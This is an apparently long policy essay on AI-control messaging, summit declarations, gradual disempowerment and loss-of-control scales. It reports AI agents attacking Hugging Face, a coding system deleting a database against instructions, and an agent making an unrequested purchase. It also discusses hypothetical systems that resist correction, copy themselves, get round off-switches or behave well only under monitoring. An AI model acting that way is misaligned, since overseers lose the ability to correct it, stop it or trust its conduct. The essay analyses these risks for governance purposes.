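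The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) puts innovation and inclusivity beside safety in its title. Yet the ministers were more precise about losing control than the leaders at Bletchley had been. Dawn's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit* quotes their description of models that might get around safeguards, manipulate and deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves. The ministers also agreed to work out shared thresholds for when such a risk becomes severe. China attended but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024).

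The Paris statement praised the safety work of the two earlier summits and moved on to access, jobs and sustainability. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) no longer uses the word "risk". It covers seven themes, from skills to energy efficiency, and its passage on trust recommends voluntary measures led by industry. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

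Breadth doesn't seem to explain the weaker wording, although it looks as if concern about catastrophe got lost as more people and topics came in. If breadth were the cause, the wording should have weakened from the start. The Bletchley text already covered fairness, privacy and bias, and the Seoul text added topics while becoming more specific about control.

The break came between the Seoul and Paris summits, when much else changed. France took over as host with its own priorities. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published as the Seoul summit ended, already mentioned that countries were stressing innovation and inclusivity ahead of the French meeting. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would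 not win the AI future. Britain's change of government explains less of the break, because Labour complained, among other things, that the Paris text did not deal well enough with national security.

The new hosts and the new American government therefore look like a better explanation than breadth, although four meetings are too few to settle it. Growth and access to AI displaced everyday worries as well as catastrophic ones. The New Delhi declaration also leaves out "appropriate human oversight", which governments at Bletchley had listed among the things they needed to address. If everyday worries had crowded out catastrophic ones, the everyday worries should still be there.

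### Small laws and narrow messages

Defenders of the broad message can reply that modest laws make stronger ones easier to put in place later. Under the Kill Switch Act, a federal cybersecurity agency would have to decide which models and incidents the law covers, and anyone enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have to answer similar questions. California passed a law on catastrophic risk within a year of vetoing an earlier bill, by asking developers for published plans and incident reports instead of the earlier bill's stricter duties.

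This reply is stronger for some laws than for others. Officials who inspect an insurer's software learn about medical criteria and patient records, but that will not help them test whether a model can copy itself to another server. Senate Bill 1120 could remain in force for decades without bringing a superintelligence ban any closer. By contrast, a law that requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour gives the government knowledge it could use later.

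They can also say that the public might never have listened to a narrow message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. Online searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low despite the Center for AI Safety's famous 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

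Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns about everyday harms can create public demand for measures against AI's larger risks. Their message test supports the first half of that argument, that everyday harms move people. It did not track whether people who worried about children went on to support limits on superintelligence, and critics of the broad message doubt that many would.

Lawmakers are also a different audience from the public. ControlAI has won over many British lawmakers by talking about extinction. In the US, Sanders and Casar included the "disempowerment of humanity" in their definition of superintelligence, so the narrow message has reached Congress, though only a few members have acted on it.

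The broad coalition may have helped the bill a little. Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September, eight days before he presented the bill, though he and Casar might well have gone ahead without the coalition.

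## The case that the phrase hides which humans hold control

Defenders and critics of the broad message disagree about whether it helps prevent a catastrophe, but both want humans to be in control. Labour and economic-justice groups ask which humans would have that control.

Suppose a warehouse manager uses software that sets how many items each packer must handle in an hour. The manager understands how the software works and can change the target or switch it off. These are roughly the powers that Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives to overseers. A packer who falls behind gets a warning and has none of these powers. The software is under human control, but only the manager has that control.

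A government can use AI that it fully controls against its own citizens. A police force, for example, might use its software to track people who attended a protest. In the extreme case, replacing soldiers with obedient drones would remove a check on power, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

Users and companies also want different things. A company that earns money from attention may design a companion chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking past midnight, and if the chatbot does that, it is working as the company intended.

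Nobody in these examples has lost control of an AI system. "Humanity must remain in control" groups the manager and the packer together, even though better control over the software could leave the packer worse off. The same problem arises with catastrophic risk. If a president or a company used obedient AI to take power permanently, a few humans would keep their say over the future while most people lost theirs.

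People who worry about superintelligence can answer that who controls a system matters only if somebody can control it. If it escaped everyone's control, the manager would be as helpless as the packer. That is a good reason to work on keeping AI systems controllable, but success would not resolve the packer's complaint, and it would make it more important who gives the orders.

### "Used on us, not by us"

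In July 2025, days before President Trump published his AI plan, more than 90 American organisations launched a rival, the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, was among them. Its directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, accused the White House of promoting AI that is "used on us, not by us".

The coalition wants teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected to drive decisions about where and how AI is used. They could also decide that some kinds of AI should never be used. This goes further than a right to overrule a machine. Under Article 14, a nurse might be able to reject a program's advice about a patient, but the hospital would still decide whether to buy the program and how many nurses to employ alongside it. Cathy Kennedy, president of National Nurses United, said at the launch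 that nurses support AI that helps them care for patients, but not AI that the industry uses to cut labour costs.

The plan's supporters overlap with the people who say "keep humans in control". The American Federation of Teachers and Ekō belong to the coalition supporting the plan and also back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which appeared eight months later. They evidently find the two messages compatible.

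Naming the people who should decide doesn't settle what happens when they disagree, for example if teachers want a classroom chatbot that parents oppose. The launch statement left member organisations to work out how to achieve its goals, so this coalition also agreed on broad aims before agreeing on all the details.

The British think tank IPPR also warns that, without decisive intervention, AI could concentrate economic power in a few technology firms.

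### Making human roles visible

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has turned this concern into advice for campaigners. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that people tend to see AI as opposed to humankind. This makes it hard for them to notice the humans who build and use AI, so AI looks more independent than it is. A slogan about humans keeping control of AI could easily reinforce that habit, although FrameWorks did not test one.

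*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute's toolkit for campaigners, has a section headed "Make Human Roles Visible at Every Stage". It advises campaigners to point out that people choose a system's purpose, select and clean the data, design and test the system, and decide how to use its results. It also advises them to say who holds power, who benefits and who bears the risks.

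For the woman refused a loan, this would mean replacing "an algorithm turned her down" with a longer account that shows whom she could hold responsible. A company trained the program on past lending decisions, a bank bought it, and a manager barred staff from changing the result.

FrameWorks found that explaining the human role in AI made people less likely to believe that AI can function without humans. It tested its messages on 8,255 people across the United States, 7,867 of them in three online survey experiments. In these, it randomly assigned people to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing, then asked both groups the same questions about AI, bias and policy. It also ran a pilot survey of 250 people, 100 short interviews and six focus groups of six people each.

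The FrameWorks Institute experiments are only indirect evidence about "human control". According to the methods supplement, the survey messages were all about how AI works and its bias, so the experiments can't show whether "keep humans in control" hides conflicts of interest, or whether naming the powerful works better. Comparing a message with no message also shows only that the message works better than saying nothing.

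The research is also old for this subject. FrameWorks says it tested messages from December 2022 to August 2024, but dates the survey experiments to between July 2022 and March 2023. By either set of dates, most of the participants answered before AI agents were in wide use. FrameWorks recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. That definition fits software for scoring loan applications more closely than it fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

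FrameWorks's advice conflicts more deeply with campaigns about catastrophe. FrameWorks wants to reduce the fear that AI will take over, and counts it as a benefit when a message pushes "existential fears" into the background. It tells campaigners not to describe AI as having its own intentions or as an unstoppable force. This advice could help a campaign about biased welfare software, but a campaign for a ban on superintelligence would have to give up its main argument to follow it.

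The advice on human roles is easier to reconcile with that campaign. People at OpenAI chose to train the agents, give them hacking exercises and rely on safeguards that failed. The company did not choose the attack on Hugging Face or know about it while it was happening. A campaigner can therefore name the decisions people made and still say that the company lost control.

### Control over another being

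The philosopher Sven Nyholm raises a different objection, that control is not always good. In a 2022 article, he points out that writers on AI risk usually assume more human control is better. Yet we admire self-control and condemn anyone who wants complete control over another person. The more a robot resembles a human, Nyholm argues, the more troubling it is to want complete control of it, at least because of what that wish represents. If controlling a technology is more like controlling oneself, the problem does not arise.

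In reply, Vacek suggests that people need only considerable, not complete, control over AI. He also doubts that controlling another human is wrong by default, since it can be acceptable when one person is responsible for what another does or acts through them, as may be the case with an employer and an employee.

Vacek's reply weakens the objection to control as such, but it brings back the question of who holds that control. An employer's authority is acceptable partly because it has limits and the employer has to answer for misusing it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* tries to avoid Nyholm's problem altogether by opposing the design of AI systems that would deserve legal personhood.

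### An endorsement from Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has signed the Declaration, even though the Future of Life Institute kept the AI industry out of the New Orleans meeting. In November 2025 he had announced a Microsoft team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meant to serve people and stay under their control. The Declaration's conditional ban would cover that project.

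His signature could be a success for the campaign. The text he signed includes liability for developers, outside review and criminal penalties for executives. Legislators will find it harder to dismiss these rules as hostile to technology if a senior figure at one of the world's largest companies wants governments to impose them.

It could also mean that people who sign the Declaration commit to little. Suleyman can believe that his team will eventually meet the conditions for lifting the ban, and a signature doesn't oblige Microsoft to stop work in the meantime. The critics' objection has some force here, because superintelligence that reliably obeyed Microsoft would be under human control.

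Broad wording can't fully explain why AI executives sign these statements. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which was narrow and alarming, and went on building more powerful systems. Executives are apparently willing to sign both broad and narrow statements as long as no binding commitments follow.

A better test would be whether Suleyman supports a law that lets someone outside Microsoft stop one of its projects. Until that is known, his name is weak evidence either way. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* warns of a related danger: the industry could attract people who are hopeful about AI by promising responsible innovation while replacing enforceable rules with voluntary commitments.

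### Billionaires as the common opponent

Campaigners who want to name the people in control have another message, reining in the power of billionaires, that might unite left and right. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, reports that it was the only message tested that bridged the divide between supporters of the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist party Reform UK.

YouGov asked 2,911 British adults to choose between reining in the unchecked power of billionaires and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Reining in billionaires was chosen by 63.5%, and supporting business and engineers by 27.1%. The survey ran online between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Diffusion, a research organisation run by Daniel Stone, worked on the study with CPS Insights. The Minderoo Foundation paid for the work, and Stone says it had no role in the design or conclusions.

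| Party the voter would choose | For business and engineers | Against billionaires' power | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Reform UK | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Labour | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| Green | 6% | 90% | 4% |

It is striking that a majority of Reform voters chose the message about billionaires, which sounds left-wing. But the alternative was a statement in favour of business, not one about "human control", and neither option mentioned a regulator or a ban. Someone who simply wanted higher taxes on the rich could have chosen the message about billionaires.

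The study also tested two fuller versions of the message. One accused billionaires and wealthy corporations of using technologies such as AI to enrich themselves at the expense of jobs and wages. The other named the same groups as having too much control, accusing them of using these technologies to "take over and control too many aspects of our lives".

Stone sorted the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. Among the "Market Optimists", the group most favourable to AI companies, support for reining in billionaires was 31% with the version about wealth and 42% with the version about control. Among the "Alarmed Populists", it was 91% and 85%. Stone writes that the version about control did slightly better with the most populist groups, but it did six points worse with the Alarmed Populists. The margins of error for single groups are larger than the survey's overall 2.7 points, so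 small differences mean little.

Other results in the study cast doubt on the claim that only one message bridges the divide. Stone also played people five recorded messages and asked them to rate how persuasive each was from 0 to 100. A call for an independent regulator scored 77 with the "Pragmatic Sceptics", many of whom were moving to the Greens, and 72 with the "Disengaged Traditionalists", who were moving towards Reform. A message about catastrophic risk that ended by asking the government to keep "AI under human control" scored about 71 with both. These ratings can't be compared directly with a choice between two statements, but they show no sign that the other messages divided the two groups.

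Diffusion's summary page, *UK AI Compass*, says that 63.5% want to rein in "the US tech billionaires behind AI", but the survey question in the full report covered billionaires and wealthy corporations in general. The summary page also puts Labour support at 73%, while the full report puts it at 62%.

Diffusion has contributed opinion research to a Californian project alongside the AI Now Institute and TechEquity, both members of the People's AI Action Plan coalition. The survey's finding suits the politics of these partners, which doesn't discredit it but is a reason for another team to repeat the survey. The party figures may also be out of date, since Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister in June 2026 (Chatham House, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026).

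Blaming the powerful can also make people give up. Research for JRF, a British anti-poverty organisation, on messages about inequality found that campaigners risk this when they say the system is rigged. Yet JRF's *Talking about wealth inequality* also reports that support for measures such as redistribution increased when messages started with harmful sources and uses of wealth, then linked them to the wider system. Fatalism is a serious danger with AI, because 80% of the people Stone surveyed distrusted the government's ability to control it.

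An anti-billionaire coalition would have different members from the Declaration's. Richard Branson, who signed the Declaration, might not join, and the Conservatives in Stone's survey were evenly split. The coalition also would not solve the conflict between citizens and states, because a government could restrain the owners of AI companies by taking over their systems. A superintelligence that nobody could control would be just as dangerous under public ownership.

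### The Declaration's part on power

Defenders of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* can reply that it already deals with who holds control. Its preamble warns against "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines", and one of its five parts is about power concentrated in companies or governments. It also says that companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them, and that AI working in fields such as medicine or law must meet the same duties to clients as a human professional.

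The separate part on power is a good answer to anyone who accuses the Declaration of ignoring the subject. But by including it, the Declaration concedes the critics' main point, since that part would be unnecessary if human control were enough. This is a problem for campaigns that use the slogan alone, but not for the Declaration.

The measures that people describe as human control in fact give it to very different people.

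| Rule or proposal | Who could stop or overrule a system, or refuse its use |
|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | An overseer whom the employer or agency appoints |
| The Declaration's "Off-Switch" | The system's operators, often the company itself |
| The AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, and the US Department of Homeland Security |
| The Declaration's "Independent Oversight" | A reviewer from outside the industry |
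| The Declaration's "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" | The public, by means the text does not specify |
| The People's AI Action Plan | Workers, parents and the communities most affected |

A company could accept the first two without giving up any power to outsiders. The Kill Switch Act would take some power from the company, but a person who fears the government more than OpenAI might think that makes things worse. The conditional ban on superintelligence avoids the choice between company and government control for as long as it lasts, because nobody would be allowed to build the system. People who worry about concentrated power therefore have a reason to support the ban, even if they doubt that AI would ever escape control.

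The ban would not help the warehouse packer, and neither would democratic support for AI at work if most voters liked cheap deliveries. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplement to the Declaration comes closer to helping because it calls for broader collective bargaining, which could let packers negotiate the hourly target with the manager.

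## Whether everyday and civilizational loss of control are one problem

Suppose a benefits agency stops employing people who can assess claims by hand because its software does the job. Years later, people discover that the software has wrongly rejected claims from thousands of families, and nobody at the agency knows how to take over. Someone worried about civilizational disempowerment might describe humanity's future in much the same way, as one in which people hand over a task, forget how to do it and cannot take it back.

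If everyday and civilizational loss of control are the same problem at different scales, "keep humans in control" describes it accurately, and someone who joined the cause over a refused benefit already understands much of the case for preventing a catastrophe. If they are separate problems, the phrase encourages people to think that solving one will solve the other.

*Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on LessWrong, treats everyday and civilizational loss of control as one problem. It defines disempowerment as any loss of people's influence over decisions, infrastructure and the future of the systems they live in. Its examples include both an individual's loss of agency and humanity's loss of the ability to steer. But a shared definition doesn't show that two problems have the same causes or cures. Cancer and flu are both illnesses, yet they differ in both. The causes and cures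 of everyday loss of control have a lot in common with those of gradual disempowerment and much less with those of a sudden takeover.

### Four requirements for control

Chin and colleagues give a detailed account of what the small and large cases share. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, they argue, a person, an organisation or a society needs four things to have it:

- The ability to set goals and change them. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can still save the holiday by booking a later flight.
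- A working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, acting, and then sensing again. A thermostat does this all day.
- Enough capacity to respond. A heater that copes with a normal winter may be too weak for a blizzard. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this "requisite variety" in 1956.
- Parts that work towards the goals of the whole. If a delivery company pays a bonus for every barcode its drivers scan at the right address, a driver can scan the parcel and keep it.

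A benefits office can fail on all four. Its goal is to pay the people who qualify and nobody else. If the rules change and the office can't afford the supplier's price for updating the software, it can no longer change the software's goal to match. If it counts cases of fraud but not families who give up after a wrongful refusal, it can't detect those mistakes. If staff see the mistakes but have no authority to reverse them, the mistakes go uncorrected. Ten staff might handle 40 appeals a week, but not 4,000 after a faulty update.

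Chin and colleagues illustrate the fourth failure, parts that work against the whole, with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, authorities used AI to flag applicants as fraud risks and wrongly accused thousands of families. The system presumably looked for features related to nationality and income patterns rather than for fraud itself.

A whole society can fail in the same ways. Humanity's goals emerge from argument, trade, elections and culture without anyone setting them, so AI could shift them by filtering which ideas reach people. Society also has control loops. For example, scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

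Its capacity comes partly from variety, because different people and institutions make different mistakes at different times. That protection shrinks when they all rely on a few similar AI models. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the 2025 market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. As for alignment, social media companies may promote whatever keeps people scrolling, even if few of those people would endorse it on reflection.

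The same checklist works for both everyday and civilizational loss of control, but this is only weak evidence that the problems are related, because Chin and colleagues also apply it to truck drivers and the sinking of the Titanic. They acknowledge that humanity differs in kind from an organisation, since it has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop.

They also think the most important question about any loss of control is whether people can recover from it. The Netherlands could still respond to what the benefits office had done because other institutions stand above the office. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, though this came years too late for many of the families. If humanity lost control of its future, no higher authority could step in.

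### From many small decisions to one large loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how small losses of control could add up to a permanent one without any AI system rebelling. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and the army.

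Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than the deliberate influence and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

AI could make people economically unnecessary. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper, workers had received about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending made up around 70% of the economy. Most people rely on earnings from work to fund their spending. If AI did most of the work better or more cheaply, they would lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their importance as customers, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

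This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insisted on strict human oversight could fall behind a rival that let AI decide, and countries would face similar pressure from other countries. One institution also could not easily make up for another's failure. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for money on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

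In that future, the everyday problem would be part of the civilizational one. If most people lived on state payments, something like a benefits office would decide their income, and the right to challenge its decisions would matter far more than it does now. But even a perfect appeals system would not make the state depend on its citizens again.

One objection is that the argument underrates law and moral conviction, since many governments support people who will never work again, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote, and that they live among workers, taxpayers and soldiers who would object if the state abandoned them. There is no direct test, because every state so far has needed a large share of its people.

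### A committee that gives away its seats

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American non-profit research organisation RAND, propose a way to measure this kind of loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a question if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer have that power without any one of its members. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

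A small committee shows how these measures work. Suppose five people decide by majority which medical treatments a health service will pay for. Any three of them can settle a question, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. Now suppose AI systems replace the members one at a time.

| AI seats | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
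|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the humans can still decide alone, but only if all three agree. If one disagrees, that person can win by voting with the two AI members. With three AI seats, the committee still meets and the two remaining humans still vote, but they can neither pass anything by themselves nor block anything the AI members agree on.

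The same threshold determines whether the humans can reverse their decision. With two AI seats, the three humans can vote to take both seats back. With three AI seats, the two remaining humans can't do so if the AI members vote together against it, and someone outside the committee, such as a health minister, would have to step in.

Most of the change happens before anyone loses a vote. The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. The third removes only one, but that ends the humans' power to decide alone. A committee that tracked the makeup of its coalitions would have a warning two replacements earlier. Tracking the size of the minimal coalitions would give no warning, because it stays at three throughout.

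Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement, because AI gains decision-making power. In the second, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. For example, the committee might abolish two seats and leave three humans, any two of whom could then decide. In the third, AI agenda control, AI affects which options people see. For example, all five humans might keep their seats while a program cuts 200 possible treatments down to three before each meeting. Any three members could still choose among those treatments, but they might never learn what the other 197 were, and counting seats would not reveal this problem.

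The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. The committee never reaches it, since even five AI members can form ten different majorities. Its humans lose control well before that stage. A human dictator would also fit the definition of the end state, so anyone using the model to track human control has to check who is in the coalitions as well as how many remain.

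The same measures apply to a benefits panel, a company board and a parliament, so the model supports the view that everyday and civilizational loss of control can be the same process at different scales. It doesn't show that real institutions are far along in that process. AI systems rarely have a formal vote. They make recommendations instead, so anyone measuring human control would have to decide when a person who always accepts them has in effect given their vote to the system.

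### When a system resists being withdrawn

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. They might no longer have the skills, removing AI from so many organisations might be too costly and complex, and AI systems that held power might not give it back. A benefits agency with old software and no trained assessors already has mild versions of the first two problems, but not the third, because its software wouldn't resist being replaced.

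The strongest reason for seeing two problems is that a more capable system might resist correction. When the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant, service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. In Arkansas, a judge stopped the use of a formula that cut home care. Neither program did anything to prevent these corrections. If correction would interfere with a more capable system's goal, the system might hide what it was doing, copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of stopping it.

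Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a scale that takes this into account. They grade incidents by severity (how many people an incident affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The scale has three levels:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. In one case, a coding system deleted a company's database after people had told it to change nothing. In another, an OpenAI agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
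- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Stix and her colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Eight of those were bounded and four ended in extinction. All 12 would cost more than about $1.4 billion, a threshold based on one that the US government has used for national emergencies. They judged that no real AI incident had reached that level as of November 2025.

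The scale separates small malfunctions from huge ones, but it is less useful for comparing a refused benefit with the end of human power. Deviation means that a system strays from what people intended, but the Arkansas formula did what the state wanted. Apollo Research also leaves human disempowerment out of the scale because it is too uncertain. The researchers used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph can't show an incident that costs little but is hard to stop, or one that costs a lot but is easy to stop. Such incidents would show whether persistence sets catastrophic loss of control apart.

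The *International AI Safety Report* makes a more helpful distinction between passive and active loss of control, as described in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). Loss of control is passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight and active when an AI system behaves in ways that undermine that oversight. An official who approves every score without looking has lost control passively, and a society that let AI run its companies and ministries for convenience would lose it the same way. A sudden takeover would be active. Whether the loss is passive or active therefore matters more than its size.

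Barrett and colleagues also show how far ordinary engineering might apply to AI by adapting a method from industries such as aviation that treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst draws the system as a loop, with a controller, the process it controls, and the sensors and actuators that connect them, then asks how each part could fail. The method works for AI systems in use today, and they try it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that monitors chat messages. They call it an open question whether the method would work for AI as capable as people, or more so. Unlike a boiler, such AI might work out how to defeat its controls.

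Even so, passive loss could make active loss possible. Apollo Research expects economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI more important work, more access and less supervision, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". After that, a system with the wrong goals, or an ordinary malfunction, could cause a catastrophe. Decisions about everyday oversight would help determine how vulnerable society became, just as OpenAI's failure to notice what its agents were doing gave them time to attack Hugging Face. The two problems would then be causally connected, but someone could still solve one without solving the other.

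### Which remedies carry over

The same four remedies do different amounts of good in a benefits office, in gradual disempowerment and against a system that resists correction.

| Remedy | Benefits office | Gradual disempowerment | A system that resists correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to overrule or stop AI | Works if staff have time and information | Works while people still hold enough of the deciding positions | Works only until the system can get round it |
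| Keeping human skill | Lets staff take over | Lets institutions take tasks back | Helps people cope after a shutdown but can't bring one about |
| A reviewer for each decision | Often practical | Too slow and too narrow | Fails if the system misleads reviewers |
| Limits on what AI can access | Contains mistakes | Slows the transfer of power | Useful if people set them early enough |

The principle that people should be able to overrule carries over best from everyday to civilizational cases, but what they need in order to do it varies. An official needs permission to change a score, and people on the committee need a majority. With a highly capable system, people need an off-switch that it can't disable and the will to use it early, perhaps while the system is still making money.

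There is already some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which participants practised fractions with an AI assistant that the researchers then took away without warning. Those participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who never had the assistant. In another study, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding growths that can turn into cancer.

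Better AI could make this worse. In a model that MIT describes, people put less effort into learning when AI gives them good answers, and shared knowledge, which depends on that effort, declines. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. A benefits office that improves its software may therefore need to work harder to maintain its staff's skills, even though the improvement helps claimants in the meantime.

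Keeping human skill also costs money, which is a harder problem across a whole economy than in one office. A minister can order an office to keep ten trained assessors, but a company that paid for spare experts would be at a disadvantage unless its competitors had to do the same. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure, and that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making.

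Checking every decision is the everyday safeguard that is hardest to apply across a whole civilization. If an office makes 500 decisions a day and each check takes six minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours, or about seven people working seven-hour days. Five million decisions a day would take more than 71,000 people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do so much work, so fast and with such complexity, that close human oversight may not be effective. Using AI to do the checking would save people time, but it would also hand another task to AI.

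Sampling solves part of this. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong. Checking 1,000 at random would normally give an estimate within about one and a half percentage points of the true figure, whether the system had made 100,000 decisions or five million. But this assumes that reviewers can recognise a mistake and that the system behaves the same when nobody is checking. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of evaluation and monitoring among the model abilities that could help cause loss of control. If a model behaved well only in the decisions it expected someone to check, a larger sample would make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

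Even honest and accurate reviews would miss gradual disempowerment. Each decision to replace a member of the treatment committee might be reasonable, and a reviewer who looked at them separately could approve all five. Someone also has to keep track of how many members have been replaced overall.

Limits on access work in all three cases because they don't depend on catching each mistake. Apollo Research recommends giving a system only the access and authority it needs for its task. A program that scores claims doesn't need the power to stop payments, and an agent that tests software may not need the internet. These limits are much less useful once people rely on a system with broad access, or if the system can persuade someone to lift them.

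A campaign can therefore truthfully say that fighting for officials who can overrule software, and for workplaces that keep skilled staff, is part of preventing gradual disempowerment. But it would mislead people if it suggested that these measures would be enough to contain a superintelligence.

### Evidence that would help to settle it

RAND suggests tracking how often people overrule AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system may make decisions on. If all three moved in the wrong direction across hospitals, banks and government departments, that would support the idea that many small losses of control are adding up.

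The number of times people overrule AI can be misleading by itself, though. Suppose a benefits program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and staff correct 80 of them. Two years later, they correct only 20. That drop is no cause for concern if the program now makes only 25 mistakes, because staff still catch 80% of them, but if it still makes 100, they catch only 20%. Frequent corrections aren't always good either, as the European Commission's hiring experiment showed. The share of mistakes that staff catch matters more, and agencies could measure it with planted errors, as the makers of CV-screening tools could.

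An agency could also switch off its AI software for a week to see whether staff can still process claims. If agencies that had used AI for longer did worse each year, maintaining human skill would become more urgent. If they recovered quickly, everyday delegation would seem less likely to lead to permanent disempowerment.

Serious incidents with advanced AI would be evidence on whether active loss of control is the same problem as the everyday kind. If investigators usually traced them to ordinary weaknesses, such as too much access or nobody watching, better everyday oversight would prevent many of them. If trained people with enough time, information and authority still lost control because a system had deceived them or got round the off-switch, that would be a reason to treat catastrophic loss of control as a separate problem with its own remedies. A record of few serious incidents would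 be less conclusive, since the systems people have controlled so far may be too weak to show what a superintelligence could do.

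## What surveys and message tests show

Everyday losses of control to AI may add up to a loss of control for civilization as a whole, but a campaign that relies on this link needs its supporters to see it. In polls, Americans overwhelmingly favour keeping humans in control of AI. It is less clear what kind of control they mean and what they would give up to keep it.

### Control, children and privacy in one answer

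The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026 and had them choose between two statements. According to the summary of the resulting *New Poll* (2026), 80% support "keeping humans in charge of AI" and 10% favour fast development with light rules. The institute released the poll with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

Statement A described a future in which AI serves people instead of replacing them, and humans stay in charge. It also included limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights, and corporate accountability for harm. Statement B described a future in which AI progresses fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets determine what works.

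The 80% who chose statement A preferred a package of protections, including human control, to light regulation. Statement B, the light-regulation option, doesn't propose handing control to machines. A parent worried only about chatbots would choose A, and so would someone who wants to sue an AI company or keep their medical records private.

When the institute also asked about control by itself, 77% said that AI must stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to understand and stop the systems. Only 11% preferred to give AI more independence for speed and scale. The 77% is so close to the support for Statement A that the statement's promises about children and privacy probably added little to its appeal. But even the narrower statement covers both single decisions and runaway AI systems.

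Agreement was lower for the principles most directly about catastrophic risks. Eighty-five percent agreed that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI systems, and 83% wanted operators to be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. A smaller majority, 76%, opposed designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, while 9% disagreed and 22% took neither side.

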